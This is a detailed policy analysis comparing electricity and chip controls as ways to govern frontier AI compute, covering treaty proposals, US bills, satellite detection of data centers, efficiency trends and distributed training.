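International proposals use electricity mainly to find hidden data centers and to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI and sorts their measures into 34 kinds. Five of the proposals include monitoring power consumption, and seven include a register of chip locations. None of the 34 is a condition on connecting to the grid.

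One of the eight, a 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and others, would have countries move their AI chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't tell what some of the hardware was doing, the operator would have to power it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it was off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Shutdown works only for chips that inspectors already know about.

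The limits in these proposals are amounts of computation. Four of the eight prohibit training above a certain total, from 10^24 FLOP in the Scher draft to 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Those last two also limit a cluster's speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively. At the GB200 rack's efficiency, computing equipment running at these speeds would draw about 8 MW and 81 MW.

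Licensing would start at a hundredth of those speeds. In *A Narrow Path*, that corresponds to about 81 kilowatts, less than a single NVL72 rack uses. A power utility might notice an 81-megawatt customer, but it has no practical way to license every customer that uses 81 kilowatts, so enforcing an agreement this strict would require counting chips.

### Electricity in the US bills of late 2026

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The paper's comparison of the proposals includes no duty that depends on how much electricity a site uses.

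The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, introduced in July, based a developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to covering electricity. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a Commerce Department center limit the growth of "inputs to the development of frontier models." Electricity is an input in the ordinary sense, so the center might try to cap how much power a developer uses. It would more likely cap computation, which more closely measures how much training a developer can do. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could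 issue emergency orders to halt AI systems almost immediately.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would also rely on developers to handle emergencies. Companies with the most powerful AI systems would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If either bill became law, cutting the power would mainly be useful when a company disobeyed an order or had lost control of its system.

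Other AI rules use computation thresholds. Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A draft bill by Anthropic would treat models above the same threshold as frontier models, according to a post by the investor David Sacks quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

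A power threshold would be a poor substitute for a threshold based on computing operations. Under the same assumptions, the 500-megawatt site could perform 10^25 operations in about 16 hours, and a 10-megawatt site could do so in about a month. The smaller site is well below the 75 megawatts at which some of Texas's duties begin. Lowering the power threshold to 10 megawatts would cover many factories and ordinary data centers, so officials would still have to ask each one whether it trained large AI models.

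Congress has been more willing to attach duties to electricity supply when the issue is money. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). A future Congress could add AI disclosure requirements to a similar bill, but the bill might then lose some of that support, since many people who want data centers to cover their own costs have no settled view on how to regulate AI models.

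## What can outsiders learn from a site's size and power use?

Outsiders can use satellite images and public records to recognize most large AI data centers and usually estimate their power to within a factor of 1.4. Estimates of computing capacity are less reliable because they depend on which chips are inside. Outsiders can't tell what the chips are computing, and sites below about 10 MW are hard to find.

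A government can use disclosure rules to get much of this information about sites in its territory. It still needs outside evidence to check what developers declare and to learn about sites in other countries.

### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its survey of AI data centers works. A search for a data center usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They scanned satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

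An AI data center can be the same size and shape as a warehouse, but it has cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of box-shaped backup generators, and a substation close by. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show fans, but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Counting fans takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters, which can cost thousands of dollars each.

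Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit that lists the number and size of its generators. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

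Satellite images are also a good way to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a 100-megawatt project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

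Generating power on site gives outsiders more equipment to count. Photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site by April 2025, although its permits were for 15. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from that October shows 12.

### From fans to megawatts

Because a data center's electricity ends up as heat, the size of its cooling system is a clue to its power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

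power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = power of computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, and by the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

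144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

This is a close match, but it tests only the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing equipment at just 79 MW per building. Google may have installed spare cooling towers, or sized the towers for very hot days or denser chips later. Someone who counted the towers and assumed they were all needed would have estimated more than twice as much computing power as Epoch AI did.

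The specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, but the predictions have been between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence. Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same reference values, so it will probably be somewhat less accurate at new sites. The factor of 1.4 comes from a further analysis, which found that estimates of computing power would be within that factor of the true value 80 percent of the time.

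Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building's size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Working through the Abilene site

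OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight similar buildings. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, based on the substations, cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the developer, Crusoe, reported 103 MW of computing equipment per building. Dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the standard assumption. The number of GPUs then follows from the power each one needs. A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 racks draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.14 to cover network switches and other computing equipment:

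103,000 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 49,000 GPUs

Epoch AI's own figure is about 50,000 GPUs per building. Each can do about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100, so a building has the computing capacity of about 127,000 H100s. The eight buildings together have 824 MW of computing equipment and the capacity of just over a million H100s.

At a peak PUE of 1.4, the same calculation gives 47,000 GPUs per building with the lowest of the six power estimates and 65,000 with the highest. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. The match with Crusoe's figure is reassuring, but the two companies are partners in the project, so it is not an independent test of the satellite method.

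Outsiders find it harder to tell when a building starts operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but a month later Oracle said that only 200 MW was operating, the equivalent of two buildings. Outsiders did have plenty of warning that the site was coming, since workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in May 2024, about 16 months before the first was fully running. Epoch AI estimated that the site's last two buildings would open in November 2026, based on how long Building 3 had taken.

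Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes two signs that the cooling was on at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia: colored streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, and water vapor above the towers. These signs are good evidence that a building is in use, but they don't show how many of its racks are full. To estimate that, Epoch AI relies on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the surrounding development area.

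### Why power doesn't settle computing capacity

Sites with the same power can have very different computing capacities. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites with those in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*.

| Site | Chip owner | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
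| Omaha | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

New Carlisle uses the most power, but Colossus 2 has over a third more computing capacity. A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. Buildings at the same site can differ just as much. Google's first and third buildings in Omaha each have 79 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI estimates that the first has the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and the third has 111,000. The third building opened two years later with newer chips.

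An outsider therefore has to know or guess the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This works fairly well for a company that publishes accounts and buys from a few suppliers. If the owner is unknown, even a perfect power estimate could leave the computing capacity uncertain by a factor of two or three.

### How much computing has been located

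Tracing chips to their owners is easier than finding where they are. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and had traced 78 percent (15.7 million) to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

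These numbers appear to be H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

The 15 percent figure was also out of date by July. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it from Epoch AI's website as an estimate for November 2025, when the survey had just begun. Epoch AI reported 44 percent in September 2026, from 86 sites. By December 3 its estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

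The rapid rise suggests that the early figure was low mainly because Epoch AI had surveyed few sites. Progress may now be slowing. The survey had grown to 96 sites by late November, but coverage had risen only two percentage points since September. New data centers were also opening, which makes the percentage harder to raise. Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing.

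The ownership figures come from different evidence. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and a few other suppliers sold, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. This works because a few companies buy most of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the data cover ownership but not use or location, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

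### Why small sites are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites above about 10 MW, which they equate to 10,000 H100s, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their analysis depends largely on cooling. Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of large towers beside such a small building is unusual, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

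A 1-megawatt site typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt site needs only ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. Searching for smaller sites also means checking more data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts.

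Electricity records have the same problem, and an outsider needs the utility's help to get them. A data center's demand is high and steady day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. A 100-kilowatt data center could be mistaken for any of a vast number of businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

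The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one small study by Joshua Clymer, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real threshold could be well below 10. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers can.

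Searching a country for data centers is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and still concluded that finding them from images alone may not be feasible without already knowing where they are. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's survey, so the conclusion doesn't come from an opponent of the method. A search could also produce many false leads. A program that checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce 10,000, several times the number of data centers above 10 MW.

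The detection threshold is low enough for rules about the largest training runs, since sites such as Abilene are about a hundred times larger. It is too high for the strictest treaty proposals, which would cover clusters far below 10 MW. Sites also need less power for the same work as chips improve, so any fixed threshold becomes less useful.

### Finding a site is not the same as knowing what it does

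Cloud companies rent chips to AI developers, and the contracts for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend content.

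Google's total stock of AI chips is fairly well known, but outsiders have little evidence on how the company divides it among research, products and cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* therefore estimates the share used by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a wide range.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready for use in finding large clusters, but not sufficient by itself to identify AI training, because other heavy computing can look the same. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake other work for training, so a regulator can't know how many operators it would wrongly accuse.

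Some training also uses little power. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Training today's leading models takes far more power, but a developer could adapt an existing model with much less.

More detailed data help a lot when the operator cooperates. Ansari describes programs that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from a combination of power use, network traffic and activity inside the chips. Those measurements come from the operator's own systems, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against a deceptive operator. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power metering alone limits undeclared computation only weakly.

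Metering is better suited to simpler checks. If an agreement requires an operator to switch off a known group of chips, a meter on their supply can show that they are drawing almost no power. A meter can also show that a site declared at 20 megawatts (MW) regularly draws 100 MW, a discrepancy the operator would need to explain.

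## Which control would last longer, electricity or chips?

Control over chips would probably last longer. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, while electricity comes from many sources, and each new generation of chips gets more computing out of the same power. Electricity controls take effect faster, because a government can cut the power to chips that companies already own. If algorithms keep improving at recent rates, neither control would keep a particular AI capability scarce for more than a few years.

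### The two controls side by side

| Test | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One leading manufacturer, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, one maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Three firms with about 85% of the gas turbine market, and many sources that need no gas turbine |
| Substitutes | Older or less efficient chips | Solar, batteries, nuclear, geothermal, spare grid capacity |
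| Mobility | Easy to ship, store and smuggle | Substations and lines stay put, but small turbines can travel |
| Jurisdiction | Countries that design and make chips | The country, state or town where the site stands |
| Speed of effect | Immediate for new deliveries, slow for chips already sold | Minutes at a working site, years for new connections |
| Reversibility | Sales can resume, but the buyer may have built its own industry by then | Power can return the same day, but a developer refused a connection may have gone elsewhere |
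| Harm to bystanders | Gradual, and spread over everyone who uses the chips | Sudden, and worst where a site also serves hospitals or banks |

Chip controls do less harm on any one day, but they can affect more people. According to research that Ansari cites, computing thresholds low enough to block dangerous small models would also disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work. A low threshold in megawatts would have the same problem.

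### Few chipmakers, many sources of power

TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company can match its scale or yield there. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with so few suppliers, governments could in the worst case halt production of new AI chips.

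No government could do the same with electricity. If the three big turbine makers refused to sell to AI companies, developers would still have other sources of power. Epoch AI reports that the United States installed about 40 GW of solar panels in 2024. It counts only a fifth of solar capacity as usable by data centers, so installing panels at that rate would support 8 GW of new data centers a year. It also reports that new geothermal plants could plausibly add 40 GW by 2035.

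Private power is also affordable. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, notes that Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with 1.7 GW of capacity at undisclosed locations. That is $2 per watt, compared with about $24 per watt for the computing hardware at Epoch AI's model site.

The concentration of chipmaking may not last. Ansari argues that the window for controls built into chips is narrowing as China invests in its own industry. The assessments Ansari collects differ on China's progress, with some placing its industry years or decades from independence and others describing its chips as approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation. Electricity rules have a similar weakness, since stricter conditions on grid power give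 developers more reason to buy generators.

### Chips already sold

Once a company delivers a chip, the company's government has little say over what the buyer does with it. But a data center needs electricity constantly, so a government that lets a site open this year can still restrict its electricity supply next year. This is the best reason to prefer electricity as a means of control.

Nvidia's A100s still rent for a good price after six years, so chips sold today could be in use well into the 2030s. Export controls apply when a chip is sold. According to Ansari, they depend on separate means of checking who ends up using the chips, catching shipments through third countries, and stopping buyers from renting equivalent chips through the cloud.

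A large stock of old chips quickly loses much of its advantage because the leading sites grow so fast. If the record for a single site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a company that owned the largest site and could buy no more chips would have 30 percent of the record after one year and 9 percent after two. It could still do whatever it did before, which may itself be dangerous, but it would no longer be competing to build the most capable models.

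Chipmakers could also design chips that need continuing permission. In the schemes Ansari reviews, a chip carries a digital license that a regulator periodically renews. In a RAND design, a chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance once its license expires. Another design puts thousands of tiny security circuits on the chip, each of which disables a piece of essential logic when its allowance runs out. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat these circuits on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would cost too much. Such a state would do better to get a hidden flaw into the chip during design or manufacturing.

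Licensed chips would remove most of electricity's advantage, because the license would apply wherever the chip went and whatever powered it. But Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If work started now, it would reach them between 2032 and 2034. Many countries would also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could switch off. Until such chips are common, cutting power is the more practical way to restrict hardware already in private hands.

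Some power supplies are hard to withhold too. A site with its own solar panels and batteries needs no further deliveries, so officials would have to go there and disconnect it. A gas turbine is easier to stop because it needs a constant supply of fuel, which a government could cut off at the pipeline.

### How quickly efficiency weakens each control

A training run that needs 100 MW today will need less on better chips. If energy efficiency improves by a fraction g each year, the power needed after t years is

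100 MW ÷ (1 + g)^t

If g is 40 percent, it falls to 10 MW after ln 10 ÷ ln 1.4, or 6.8 years. Epoch AI measured almost the same rate, a doubling every two years, which gives 6.6 years. Koomey found a slower rate of 31 percent for ordinary computers after 2000, which gives 8.6 years.

The power needed could also fall faster for some kinds of work. If the 5.4-fold efficiency gain that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks showed in early tests holds, work that now needs 100 MW would need about 19 MW after one change of hardware.

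As chips become more efficient, a rule that covers sites above 100 MW would let ten times as much computation go unregulated after about seven years. A regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold 29 percent a year, but after seven years the threshold would be about 10 MW, where outsiders start to have trouble finding sites. A rule that counts operations doesn't have this problem, because 10^26 operations are the same amount of work on any chip.

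Better algorithms weaken controls on both electricity and chips because they reduce the computation needed for a given result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how quickly this happens. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about four times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of three from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

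One of these three estimates is a guess and another is based on prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if all three had measured the same thing. The table uses them as a range and combines them with the 40 percent gain in chip efficiency.

| What shrinks | Yearly improvement | Time to shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Power for a fixed computation | 1.4 times | 6.8 years |
| Computation for a fixed capability | 2.8 to 4 times | 20 to 27 months |
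| Power for a fixed capability | 4 to 5.6 times | 16 to 20 months |

If a developer first reaches some dangerous capability with a 1 GW site, others could, at these rates, reach it with 10 MW about 32 to 40 months later. If regulators counted operations instead of megawatts, the number needed would take 40 to 53 months to fall by the same factor of a hundred. The extra time, roughly a year, would be useful but wouldn't stop the capability from spreading. The real figures could be quite different, because progress on one capability may not match the average.

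Ostrovsky reports that growth in the size of models has outweighed the gains in efficiency. As long as that continues, developers of the most capable models will need huge amounts of both power and chips. A government could keep controlling these developers for many years, even after losing control of everyone a few years behind them.

Chip controls also have an advantage over electricity controls when data centers are small. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to have trouble finding hidden data centers long before they have trouble finding hidden chip factories. A secret AI chip factory isn't feasible today, and if one became feasible, it would still be larger and easier to spot than the data centers a regulator was looking for. Tracking each chip from the factory also works for small clusters, although smuggling gets easier when a violator needs fewer chips.

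### Splitting a training run across sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can train a single model across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW example in the United States. Data centers would sit beside 23 existing gas plants from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a fiber-optic network 4,800 kilometers long would connect them.

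Every site keeps a full copy of the model. In each training step, the sites divide up a batch of text, work out how the model should change, exchange results and update their copies. The example run takes 100 days and 5 × 10^28 operations. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the exchange.

Distance accounts for little of that quarter-second, since light needs about 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending the data takes most of the time, even with links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centers, even excluding chips. At worst, the exchanges would add five days to the run.

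Companies have already started doing this on a smaller scale. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets the company's sites in those two places train the same model. Microsoft says it spread out the work because of the availability of land and power. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In November 2026, Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks for clusters too large for one data center.

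Other methods need much less bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model was 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's example, but the links were more than a million times slower.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects one piece of the model at a time from the groups, combines the versions and sends back the result. It needs only a minimum number of groups to respond, so training continues if one group stops.

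That would make an emergency power cut less effective. If a developer divided a run equally among 16 sites, cutting the power at one would remove only a sixteenth of the computing. In a simulation with 2.4 million unreliable chips, a system split into 16 groups spent 86 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for a single group. The researchers used only about a thousand real chips, so nobody knows how well this works at the largest scale. A government could cut power to the central program instead, but the developer might be able to restart it somewhere else.

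Splitting a run across sites doesn't necessarily hide it. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example average 435 MW, well above the thresholds in Irish, Texan and federal rules. To keep every site below 50 MW, the developer would need more than 200 of them. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites while they can get the power, because a divided run is harder to manage and needs permits in many places.

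Smaller runs would be easier to conceal. Epoch AI's example uses 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, which was the largest known training run in October 2025. A run the size of Grok 4 would need about 100 MW for 100 days on the same hardware. Twelve sites of just over 8 MW could supply that, and each would be below the 10 MW at which outsiders can reliably find data centers. A regulator would have to add up the sites working on one model, which requires records from the developer or a register of chips.

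Volunteers can also train models together over the internet, which leaves a government no central site where it could cut the power. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year, but forecasts that they will have less computing power than the leading developers for the rest of the decade.

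Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to keep track of who is training the leading models, but that reinforcement learning could make this harder. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored on its answers. Many separate groups of chips can generate the attempts with little communication between them, so this work is easier to spread out than earlier stages of training.

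### Building in another country

About three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States in 2025, so American electricity rules would cover most of it at first. But developers could build their next sites abroad, as cryptocurrency miners did after China's ban. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States. In most of the other eight countries they compared, it takes two to three years.

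A slow review could erase the small American lead over the other countries. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. But a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $178 million, which is less than 2 percent of the site's value. Many developers would accept that loss rather than start again in another country.

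Moving abroad also has risks. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf states. In the Carnegie model, an 18-month delay from the war would put the Emirates in fourth place.

Moving abroad helps a developer escape electricity controls much more than chip controls. A developer that leaves Texas for Finland no longer has to obey the Texas grid operator, but it still needs chips from the same few companies. A government that controls chip exports could also require foreign buyers to follow rules about electricity, such as installing a shutdown system.

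### Data centers in orbit and at sea

Some companies want to power data centers without national grids. In late 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reported that Panthalassa had raised $250 million for wave-powered data centers floating in the Pacific, and described them as an alternative to Elon Musk's push for data centers in space.

A satellite in constant sunlight would need no grid connection, but it would have to be very large. Generating 100 MW would take about 0.3 square kilometers of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. The satellite could lose heat only by radiation, and radiators at 27 degrees Celsius would need to cover about 0.12 square kilometers, even if they absorbed no heat from the sun or the Earth.

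Orbital data centers have to be launched on rockets, which are hard to hide and need government permission. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Control would therefore pass from utilities to the few countries that can launch heavy payloads. That might be easier for the United States to manage than thousands of private generators on the ground, though officials could not disconnect a satellite's power in person. The chips would still come from the same suppliers.

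### What each control can do to another country

An American limit on power for data centers would slow American developers without affecting sites in China. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, and chip export controls are meant to restrict its supply of them. A US government worried about losing its lead would be much more willing to use export controls than to ration power at home.

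Chip controls need more international cooperation than electricity controls because the main suppliers are in different countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, Micron is American, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. If one of these governments stopped cooperating, the others would have to put pressure on its companies in other ways. Most countries have no such supplier and little influence over the ones that exist. They can still decide which data centers may use their electricity, and this may be the only physical control available to a country like Ireland.

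Controlling electricity might also be more acceptable in a treaty than controlling chips. China and the United States could each promise to switch off certain sites and let inspectors check, and neither would have to let a foreign government control its chips remotely. The agreement would work only for sites both sides knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million H100-equivalents have no traceable owner, about as much computing as the whole Abilene site. They consider a hidden cluster that large unlikely, but can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

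### How soon the control is needed

Conditions on new grid connections would come late if AI powerful enough to change the balance between countries, or to escape human control, arrives within two or three years. An American project takes about 24 months from approval to operation, so a rule for projects approved from January 2027 would first affect working chips around January 2029. Of the 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracked on November 18, 2026, 76 were already operating and 20 were under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. A government that had to act quickly would need emergency powers over these sites more than better conditions on new connections.

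But many of the operating sites are far from finished. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation, of more than 9 GW planned by 2029. If the power capacity of AI data centers keeps doubling every year, today's capacity will be a quarter of the total in two years. A government could therefore still influence most of the computing of 2028 by setting conditions for switching on each new block at sites it had already approved. Developers would probably challenge rules that changed after approval in court.

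Chip controls can also affect these unfinished sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A site that got its permit and grid connection in 2025 may still need most of its chips in 2027, so a restriction on chip sales would still affect it, while a new rule about grid connections would come too late.

If decisive AI is ten years away or more, governments have time to develop licensed chips and to write conditions into every new grid connection. Waiting would also be riskier, because other countries may have built their own chip industries by then. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a computation that needs 100 megawatts today would need 120 kilowatts in twenty years, which is the power one Nvidia rack uses now.

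The fall in power may stop sooner if standard silicon reaches its possible ceiling, at about 200 times the efficiency of the best chips of 2023. Three years of progress at 40 percent a year have already used up a factor of 2.7, leaving about 73. The computation would then always need at least about 1.4 MW. That is still far too little for outsiders to notice, and algorithms could keep improving after chips stopped improving.

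### When to use both

A developer benefits from more efficient hardware only when it gets new chips. This makes a limit on power and a limit on chips worth more together than separately. Consider a 100 MW site full of today's chips, over the next seven years:

- If the government limits only its power, the owner can replace the chips and do about ten times as much computation.
- If the government limits only its chips, computation stays at today's level, but officials have no quick way to reduce it.
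- If the government limits both, computation stays at today's level and officials can lower it at any time by cutting the power.

Halving the power would reduce computation by less than half, because most chips work more efficiently when they run slower. The government could still get the reduction it wanted by cutting power a little more.

Using both also makes cheating harder. By Epoch AI's ratios for Abilene, each GPU in a GB200 rack accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment, so a site that has registered 50,000 of them should draw at most about 105 MW before cooling. If its meter shows 200 MW, it probably has unregistered chips. If the meter shows 20 MW, many of the registered GPUs may be idle or somewhere else. The utility and the chip registry would have to share their records for this to work.

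Combining electricity and chip controls is most useful for a government that wants lasting control over large sites in its own territory. Against a rival country, limiting power at home adds nothing to chip export controls and may do harm. In an emergency, cutting the power is enough to shut down a known site, as long as the operator can't start its generators. Once a few hundred ordinary-looking chips can run a dangerous system, regulators would need another approach, such as restricting access to the model before anyone can copy it.
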